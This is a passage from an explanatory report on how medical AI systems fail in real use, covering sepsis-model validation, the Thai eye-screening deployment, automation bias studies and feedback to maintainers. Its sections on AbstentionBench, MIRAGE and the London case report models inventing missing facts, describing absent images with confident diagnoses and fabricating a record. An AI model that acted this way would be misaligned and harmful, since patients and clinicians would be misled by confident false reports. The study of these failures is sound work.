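| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 1, four health systems, per stay | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Version 2, same patients, per stay | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Version 2, unadjusted, per stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Version 2, unadjusted, per prediction | 0.62 | 4% |

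The shares of correct alerts are not strictly comparable across studies, because the model caught 33% of septic patients at the 2021 threshold and about 60% at the others. The improvement is clear within the four-system study. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The first version did not maintain its performance on the same test. Early prediction is therefore possible, which strengthens the case that the first version relied on clinicians' actions. The researchers list its use of antibiotics as a predictor among the likely causes of its poor performance.

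The second version still behaved differently from place to place. Catching 60% of septic patients required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more false alarms or miss far more septic patients than it expected. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and at Michigan this rule excluded 30% of septic patients from the evaluation. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025.

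The two rows for Tuttle and colleagues describe the same model and the same patients. The per-stay method compares a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with every other patient's highest score from the entire stay. The per-prediction method checks hour by hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse faces after receiving an alert. Counted this way, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 under the per-stay method. At the four health systems, predictions judged over the next 12 hours had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85, well above 0.62. Local adjustment may explain part of that difference, but the two studies also calculated AUC differently.

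The Boston data also show how the prevalence formula can mislead. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of patients over 69 and 0.7% of those under 34. If the model's overall sensitivity (62.0%) and specificity (87.6%) had applied to both groups, about 27% of alerts for the older patients and 3% for the younger ones would have been correct. The actual figures were 13.7% and 22.9%, so alerts were less reliable in the group where sepsis was more common. Specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger one, presumably because many older patients have illnesses that resemble sepsis.

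The gap between Epic's figures and outside results extends beyond the sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations of five Epic models, including the one for sepsis, and found lower and more variable AUCs than Epic had reported.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

A model that has to rely on incidental cues to get the best test score performs worse in use. D'Amour and colleagues describe a problem that arises even when a sound model could score just as well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with nearly the same test error. Developers cannot use the test to tell these models apart, so the one they get depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting point.

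The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. By the standard formula for the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and about 5% with the second. More early case counts would not help much to choose between the pairs, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would.

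D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. On ordinary test images, the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On a harder set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two copies disagreed on about half of the images.

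They ran a similar experiment with ten copies of a model that grades photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, the same task as in the Thai clinics. The training images came from four types of camera, and they kept a fifth type for testing. The copies' AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images (287 instead of 3,712) doesn't readily explain the whole difference. A clinic that bought the fifth camera would get a better or worse model by luck, and the developer's test report wouldn't show which.

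Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but not the drop in accuracy they all share. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by about 56 points, while differences in the random numbers typically changed the result by two or three. In that experiment, the shared weakness would have been a much greater risk to a hospital than getting an unlucky copy. Random variation matters more when the shared drop is small, or when developers retrain a model that has worked well and assume that a replacement with the same test score will work equally well with the local equipment.

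### Why a classifier always answers

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, and "none of these" is usually not on it. For each class k the model computes a raw score z(k), and the software commonly converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of class k = e^z(k) / Σ e^z(j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The results always add up to 1, so one class always comes out on top. Suppose an eye model can choose between no disease, mild disease and severe disease, and a photograph of the ceiling happens to produce raw scores of 1, 2 and 6. The software then reports severe disease with a probability of about 98%. Scores of −9, −8 and −4 would give exactly the same 98%, because only the differences between the scores matter. Even if every raw score were unusually low, which might be a hint that the image resembles nothing in the training data,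 the conversion would discard that hint.

A model's stated confidence can even grow as inputs become less like the training data. Suppose a model with one input, x, reports disease with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and x ranged from −2 to 2 in the training data. At x = 2, the model reports 98%. If a unit error changes the 2 to 10, it reports 99.9999998%. Confidence depends on how far x is from the boundary between the two answers, x = 0, and a corrupted value can be very far from it. Other unfamiliar inputs fall near the boundary and get low confidence, so the number can help identify some of them, but it doesn't measure how familiar an input is.

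Developers can check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. But a model that is calibrated on one mix of cases may not be calibrated on another. If the model in the scanner example reported 94.7% confidence for every image, it would be perfectly calibrated on the old mix and about 12 points too confident on the even mix. D'Amour and colleagues found that two copies of their eye model had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Methods that pass low-confidence cases to a person have the same weakness because they rely on the model's confidence.

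### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model has no fixed list of classes and can write "I don't know" as easily as any other answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested how often 20 models did so when they should have. The benchmark draws on 20 sets of questions and includes more than 35,000 questions with no proper answer. Some rest on a false premise, some ask about events after the model's training, and others leave out a necessary fact. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary exam questions and deleted the information before the final question.

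The main score was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions for which the model declined to give a definite answer, asked for more information or pointed out the problem. Recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of questions widely recognized as having no known answer to almost zero on the medical question set MediQ. No model led on every set. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones from the same family, although scale usually helps on ordinary benchmarks.

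Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models before and after extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Abstention fell by 24% on average after the training, even in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a firm final answer after reasoning that expressed doubt. A likely cause is the way such training rewards answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than declining to answer. A carefully written instruction to the model raised abstention, but the researchers don't think it fixes the underlying problem.

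Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish near-perfect scores from near-zero ones, but small differences between models may not be meaningful. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced by their developers, so the scores provide little evidence of how often the newest models abstain.

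A model's internal state may already contain some of the information that operators need. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but that the models still fail to decline the unsolvable ones. If this holds more widely, the failure is partly due to a missing warning channel, and a maintainer with access to the model's internal state could try to build one.

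### Images that nobody supplied

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple fault, a failed image upload, by sending vision-language models, which accept both text and pictures, questions about images in 20 categories without the images. They counted a "mirage" whenever a model described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that it had no image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to such questions, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

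The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. Many runs reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but more reported a disease. These diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could receive a confident report of cancer.

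*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation that brings back the zero in the reweighting formula. Training data for these models never contain a question whose image is absent, so p(x) is zero for such inputs and the training error is the same whatever the model does with them. The paper supposes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for that question:

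P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(image | question) · P(answer | question, image)

People tend to collect and ask about images because there is something to see in them, so the likely images for a medical question show disease. If the model invents an image by averaging over the likely ones, the invented image will show disease too. This would explain the bias that Asadi and colleagues found, but the averaging is an assumption about the model's behaviour.

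Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem, because models often answer correctly without using the images. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, and four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. Using only clues in the wording and the pattern of answers, it beat every leading model they compared it with on held-out questions, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

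Some of the retained accuracy comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a model scores 60% with the images and random guessing scores 25%, guessing alone would retain 42% of the model's accuracy. Guessing cannot explain how the text-only model beat radiologists, though. The benefit of the image also varies greatly by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that supplying the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains.

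A model may also ignore an image that did arrive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone doesn't reveal this, so it compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. One matching pair proves little, because the wording may have made the answer obvious or an image the model invented may happen to resemble the real one. If removing the image rarely changes the answer over hundreds of cases, the hospital has reason to doubt that the model is reading its scans.

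## What operators are told, and why they miss errors

An operator may be the last person able to stop a model's confident wrong answer from reaching a patient. To stop it, she needs either a sign that the case is doubtful or enough skill and information to judge it herself, and a way to act on her judgement. The eye-screening system in Thailand warned the nurses operating it about doubtful photographs, but they could do little with the warnings.

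### The Thai eye clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people every year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Google Health equipped eleven clinics with a model that had graded scans with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could, in principle, return a result within ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses began to use it, based on eight months of visits in which the researchers watched screenings and interviewed staff.

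Before the model arrived, a nurse photographed each eye and sent the pictures to a specialist, usually elsewhere. Beede and colleagues found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and got results one to two weeks later. Some sent suspicious images by instant message and waited days, or occasionally hours, for a reply. One nurse said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." Most felt able to tell whether an eye showed the disease but not how severe it was.

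The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans, but nurses in the clinics worked quickly and often in poor lighting. The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room and lets in less of the flash. The developers had set the system to reject any image below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images from the clinics.

The internet connection also caused problems, because the system sent every image to a remote server for grading. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and connections sometimes failed. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she and her colleagues had screened only ten in the first two hours. That is twelve minutes per patient. Uploading one photograph of each eye would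 take only two or three of those minutes, so outages, repeated photographs or other steps must have taken up the rest.

### What the rejection message lacked

Rejecting a poor photograph is a sensible precaution, because the model would otherwise grade it, and a blurred patch can hide the damage the model should detect. The Thai system replaced some possible errors that would have gone unnoticed with visible rejections. The difficulty was what a nurse could do after a rejection.

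The system labelled the image "ungradable", and the published accounts mention no accompanying explanation. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, gives blurs and dark areas as typical causes. A nurse would need to know which fault had occurred, because the remedies differ. If the patient moved, the nurse can take another photograph. If the room is too bright, she has to darken it first. If the patient has a cataract, which clouds the lens, every photograph may come out blurred, and the patient should see a doctor anyway.

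Nurses tried to retake or edit rejected images, and sometimes wasted time doing so. A second photograph in the same light is likely to have the same fault. Editing could make the problem worse, because brightening a dark image may let it pass the quality check without restoring the missing detail, and the model would then grade a picture unlike those in its training data.

Nurses also had no effective way to override the system when it rejected an image in which they saw no disease. The study's original rules automatically referred the patient to an ophthalmologist, which meant a trip to another clinic on another day and was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily take time off work. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses responded by discouraging patients from joining the study. This spared those patients a possible trip but denied them a quick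 result, and it removed from the study some of the people whom a rejection would have affected most.

Automatic referral would also have been difficult to sustain nationally. If Thailand met its target, it would screen 2.7 million people a year. Referring a fifth of them for poor photographs alone would send 540,000 people to 200 specialists, or 2,700 each. The number could be higher, because the rejection rate counts images and each patient has two eyes. If rejections were independent between eyes and one was enough for a referral, a rate of 20% per image would affect 36% of patients (1 − 0.8²). Rejections probably cluster, since the same nurse photographs both eyes in the same room, so the share would be between 20% and 36%.

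It is unclear whether nurses should have had the final say, because their skill at reading images varied and the published accounts do not give the number of disputes in which the nurse was right. As a compromise during the study, the researchers had eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patient's medical records before anyone arranged a referral. This helped individual patients, who got a second opinion without travelling, but it did not change the threshold.

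The Thai field work used interviews and observation, which can show why a warning failed to help and why nurses worked around it, but not how often the model's grades were wrong or whether patients kept their sight. Several of the researchers worked for Google and were studying its own product, which might have made them less critical, though they did publish problems that reflected poorly on it.

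### The trial in which specialists read every image

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the accuracy of the system's grades. They assessed 7,940 patients for inclusion at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and 7,651 were eligible for analysis. The system graded the images and recommended referrals on the spot. Regional retina specialists then read every image as a safety measure, and a separate panel of specialists supplied the ground-truth grades.

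| Detection of sight-threatening disease | System | Specialists who re-read the images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The system found more of the patients with the disease than the specialists did, with almost the same specificity. This is good evidence that a model can grade well outside the laboratory. The margins of error are rather wide for a study of 7,651 people (87.1% to 95.0% for the system's sensitivity), which suggests that the panel graded only some of the participants.

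The trial is less informative about patients who got no grade. Its summary reports that 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The trial also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. A high accuracy figure is therefore compatible with the frustration that Beede and colleagues observed, because a system can grade clear photographs well and still leave many patients without a result.

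The trial also did not test what would happen without the specialists. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that the regular graders in Thailand's screening programme are not retina specialists, so results might differ if they did the second reading. Yuan and Lee also call several supposed benefits, including better follow-up attendance and more efficient use of staff, "implied but unproven". A correct referral does little for a patient if no specialist is available to treat her.

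A second reader helps more when they judge independently. Suppose a clinic refers a patient if either the system or the specialist finds disease. The system missed 8.6% of diseased patients and the specialists missed 15.2%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 1.3% of diseased patients (8.6% × 15.2%). If the specialist copied the system's grade, the pair would miss 8.6%, the same as the system alone. Two independent readers would together miss more than 1.3%, because some images are difficult for everyone, but a specialist who defers to the system still loses much of the benefit of a second reading.

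Google says its eye model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings, but that count doesn't measure how often the model errs.

### How automation can weaken its supervisors

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills fade without practice, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice when she has to take over.

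Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who control a process by hand learn what it has been doing as they go, but those who step in only during an emergency have to work this out under pressure. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely need to intervene.

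A Polish study offers some evidence that skills can fade in medicine too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

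In *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990), Donald Norman accepted that automation isolates people from the process, but he blamed poor feedback rather than the amount of automation. One of his examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control. The crew then had to take over an aircraft already out of balance, and it fell more than nine kilometres before they recovered it. Norman observed that a human co-pilot who had to keep steering harder to one side would probably have mentioned it.

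Data pipelines can also compensate for problems without alerting the operator, as when software fills a missing field with an average or a zero. By Norman's argument, the pipeline could keep doing this if it also alerted the operator. Bainbridge's argument implies that the alert would still help little if the operator no longer knew how to judge the case.

The Thai nurses told Beede and colleagues that immediate grades might help them learn to read images better, and that a matching result could persuade doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. A grade within minutes is more useful for learning than an email two weeks later. But the nurse would be learning from the model's answer, not from an eye examination. If the model made a systematic mistake on images from the clinic's camera, she could learn to make the same mistake and then treat the model's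 agreement as confirmation.

### What happens when researchers plant errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. Ordinary records reveal little about this bias because they seldom show which accepted answers were wrong. So researchers give some people faulty advice on purpose and compare their answers with those of people given good advice or none.

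In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The doctors could consult other references and were free to ignore the advice.

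Doctors who received the original advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the advice with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Training in AI evidently did not fully protect the doctors, but the experiment had no untrained group and so cannot show whether training helped somewhat. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it measures the harm from bad advice relative to good advice and cannot show whether doctors would do better with no advice.

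In an American experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in a series of written cases. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced its prediction.

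The researchers then substituted models with a built-in bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points. When the researchers also displayed the model's reasons, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small recovery could easily be due to chance. The highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have exposed the fault. But a coloured map over an X-ray is much harder to interpret than the explanation the Thai nurses needed when the system rejected an image. A plain statement that the room was too bright would have pointed them to a remedy.

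Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group chose the correct category 79.7% of the time and the most experienced group 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

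These figures can be used to estimate how far human review cushions the effect of a distribution shift. Let a be the share of cases in which the system's advice is right. Let r be the operator's accuracy when the advice is right, and w her accuracy when it is wrong. Then

final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·w

If r and w stay constant, final accuracy falls by (r − w) times the fall in a. An operator whose accuracy did not depend on the advice would have r equal to w, so the shift would not affect her accuracy. If she always copied the system, r would be 1 and w would be 0, and her accuracy would fall as much as the system's.

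In the earlier example, the model is right on 96% of images from scanner A and 70% of images from scanner B. With the mammography figures for r and w, moving all the work from A to B would reduce final accuracy from about 77% to 62% for the least experienced radiologists and from about 81% to 71% for the most experienced. Human review would offset less than half of the model's 26-point drop for the first group and more than half for the second. The calculation assumes that the radiologists would trust the system as much as before, which is plausible if nothing warns them that it has become less reliable. If they noticed the extra errors and became more cautious, they might do better.

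All these experiments contain far more errors than a useful system would normally make. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, so the experiments could understate how readily people accept a rare one. But a mistake on a written case harms no patient, and a doctor at a real bedside might check more carefully or ask the patient a question. The experiments show convincingly that bad advice lowers accuracy, but the effect in a hospital could be larger or smaller.

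### Cases in which people and models did better together

Advice from a good model often improves people's decisions. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 92 doctors. The doctors scored about 6.5 points higher on decisions about treatment and further tests when they could use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not test how doctors handle a misleading answer.

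*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* describes an experiment in which nine ophthalmologists each read 1,804 retinal images, some with a model's predictions and maps of the image areas behind those predictions. Sayres, Taly and colleagues found in a full journal report from 2019, with ten readers, that the model's grades raised the readers' average sensitivity for moderate or worse disease from 79.4% to 87.5%, with little change in specificity. Retina specialists with the model's help were more accurate than either the model alone or unaided readers. The maps made readers more accurate on diseased eyes but less accurate on healthy ones, perhaps because a highlighted patch suggests that something is wrong there.

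The order in which the person and the system act may also matter. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, describes a tool used at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians acted first, and a language model then checked their notes and treatment decisions in the background, interrupting only when it found a serious concern. Independent doctors reviewed records from a sample of the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

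This arrangement addresses some of Bainbridge's concerns, because clinicians keep practising and form a view before they see the tool's output. It also makes a missed warning less harmful, at least while clinicians work as carefully as they would without the tool. They could become less careful if they came to assume that no interruption meant no mistake. A silent fault in the tool would then resemble the missing thyroid alerts in Boston. The study did not show better patient outcomes, and several of its researchers worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model, or for the clinics' owner.

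A system's accuracy when tested alone is a poor predictor of how good people's decisions will be when they use it, because people also supply its inputs. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but produced worse results than a Google search when volunteers consulted them, because of how the volunteers prompted them. The volunteers were not clinicians, and the study didn't test automation bias.

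### The false diabetes diagnosis in London

A reviewer can notice every error and still fail to stop it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but an AI-written summary in his medical record described chest pain and shortness of breath, with "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with doses.

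The summary came from Annie, a tool made by Anima Health that helps doctors' practices process incoming letters. The summary listed the sender as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode. The address resembles placeholder text from a sample letter, but neither the company nor the National Health Service (NHS) has explained publicly how it got there. This is a guess, but the tool may have failed to read the real letter and produced a plausible one, as the vision models in the previous section described images they had never received. Anima Health did not answer Fortune's questions.

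Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called the incident "a one-off case of human error". He said that a medical summariser, a member of staff who condenses documents for patients' records, had spotted the mistake and begun correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original version. Noble also said that the tool only suggests codes and a summary, and that a person must review every document before the practice files it.

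If this account is right, the summariser did not believe the false summary, so the case was not automation bias. The summariser caught the error in review, but the result of that review was lost in the next step. Better training in spotting AI errors would therefore not have helped. It might have helped if the system had displayed the chosen version once more before saving, or deleted a draft as soon as someone began to correct it.

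"Human error" describes only the last step, not where the false diagnoses came from. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool writes 100,000 summaries a year, 1% contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 99% of those. Ten faulty summaries would still enter patients' records. Halving either the tool's error rate or the share of errors that reviewers miss would prevent five of them. Calling the case a "one-off" would also need evidence, because one discovered case doesn't show how many others remain in the files.

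Nolan infers that the false record prompted the screening invitation before anyone caught the error. The day after the letter came, the patient happened to have a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis. When asked, the patient said he wasn't diabetic, and they went through the notes together. Unlike the summariser, the nurse could ask the patient, who knew his own medical history.

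Healthwatch England, a watchdog for users of health services, found that other patients had also spotted errors in AI-written records of their consultations that their doctors had missed, according to AInauten's *Doctors’ AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong*. One woman was badly shaken to read that she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that can lead to multiple sclerosis. Patients can catch these errors only if they see the record and understand it, and the NHS employee who spoke to Nolan warned that many elderly or less literate patients might never know that anything was wrong.

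## How operators' corrections fail to reach the people who maintain the system

In the London case, saving the correction to the summariser's output would have protected that patient. Protecting later patients also required the tool's maintainers to learn that it had fabricated a letter and to find out why.

A correction prevents further harm only after four steps. The operator states what is wrong, the system records that statement with the input that caused the error, and a maintainer reads it. Then either the maintainer changes the system or someone stops the action that the wrong output started.

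Let s, r, m and c be the probabilities that each of these steps succeeds once the earlier ones have. The chance that one noticed error leads to a change is

p = s · r · m · c

Suppose, with invented figures, that operators report 5% of the errors they notice and each of the other three steps works 90% of the time. Then p, the chance that a noticed error leads to a change, is about 3.6%, and making the other three steps perfect would raise it only to 5%. A recurring fault gives operators more chances to report it. If they notice it n times, and the reports succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one leads to a change is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 52% after 20 noticed errors and 98% after 100. But if nobody reads the reports, that chance stays at zero however often operators report the fault.

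### Stating what is wrong

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, added a language-model assistant to its record system. Doctors could rate each reply, pick a reason from a list and add a comment. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the 28 doctors in a one-month pilot rated 47 of 815 eligible replies (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. When the hospital opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it over five months but left only 190 ratings, on fewer than 1% of replies.

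Griot and colleagues suggest that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen, and that doctors on busy wards skip ratings because they have little time, nothing obliges them to respond and each extra detail takes another click. They did not test these explanations. So few ratings are weak evidence of how often the assistant was wrong. The share of unsatisfactory replies in the pilot could be anywhere from 2.7%, if every unrated reply was satisfactory, to 96.9%, if none was. The true share is surely nearer the lower end, since most of the doctors kept using the assistant, but the ratings cannot establish that.

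The ratings doctors did leave were often hard to use. Twenty-one of the 47 gave no reason and 29 had no comment. One doctor gave a reply a thumbs-up, which would count as a success if only the thumbs were tallied, but complained in the comment that the assistant had misreported an eye operation described in a letter.

A specific comment can be much more useful than a general one. Doctors reported four omissions from the assistant's summaries but named the missing information in only one report. The summary had left out pathology results, which the hospital's software had not indexed correctly for the assistant. That comment identified a fault that could affect many patients, while the other three reports gave a maintainer almost nothing to investigate.

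Two hospitals in Riyadh required doctors to choose a reason from a menu every time they overrode a drug alert, then prompted them to type an optional explanation. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4,446,730 such alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them, about 4,500 a day. They typed an explanation for 13,461 overrides, or 0.3%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

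The menu was hardly more informative. In 37.7% of overrides the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected", and in another 43.4% "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. About four-fifths of the recorded reasons therefore did not indicate what, if anything, was wrong. Almost 80% of all alerts warned of a duplicate drug. One known cause was that a doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could treat as duplicates. Maintainers could not learn about this problem from either of the two most common menu choices.

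Expecting a written explanation for each of 4,500 overrides a day would be unreasonable. Inpatient prescribing produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered, so typing "CCCC" was probably the quickest way to get back to the patient. Response rates can be higher when an alert is rarer or more specific. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease and found 98 typed comments for 1,243 firings, 742 of which the doctors overrode. In some comments, doctors disagreed with the recommendation. In others, they explained that the patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible.

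Maintainers also can't treat every override as a correction. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides from Riyadh and judged 79% appropriate, but only 16 out of 37 for alerts about newly recorded drug allergies. A maintainer who weakened an alert just because doctors kept overriding it might remove a warning that patients needed.

### Keeping the statement with its input

Maintainers may be unable to use even a clear complaint without the data that prompted it. Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, had an alert for patients on digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. The alert was meant to fire if a patient's potassium was below 3.0 or had not been tested for 90 days. One doctor wrote, "no potassium on file, but there was a K done!", using the chemical symbol for potassium.

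Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, found the cause by looking at the stored data. The potassium field sometimes held a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that red blood cells in the sample had burst. The rule then behaved as if there had been no test. A maintainer who read only the comment might instead have suspected a late laboratory result or a test filed under the wrong patient. After maintainers changed the rule, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977.

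That fall may overstate the improvement. Aaron and colleagues describe the new rule as firing only when the record contains a numeric potassium value below 3.0. If so, it no longer reminds doctors about patients who have had no test, and some of the 503 alerts that disappeared each week may have been useful.

The investigators could trace the cause because they had access to the patients' charts, the underlying database and the rule. In a pilot review of 100 randomly chosen alerts, however, Alsaidan's team could not open the patient's record for eight of them. Even an accessible record may have changed since the alert. A laboratory can replace "hemolyzed" with a number from a second sample an hour later, and the alert then appears to have fired for no reason.

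A useful report therefore contains the input as it stood at that moment, the output, and the version of the rule or model that produced it. The Brussels hospital tracks versions so that its staff can trace each reply to the build of the model that produced it. If a report omits the version, a maintainer may test a complaint from March against a model installed in May, find nothing wrong and close the case.

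### Getting a maintainer to read it

Doctors at Partners HealthCare had long been describing faulty alerts in the box for override reasons, often angrily (one told an alert "you are stupid"). They wrote as if someone would read their comments, but the hospital kept them for audits and did not send them to the people who maintained the alert rules. A student reviewing overrides for research happened to notice how frustrated many of the comments sounded.

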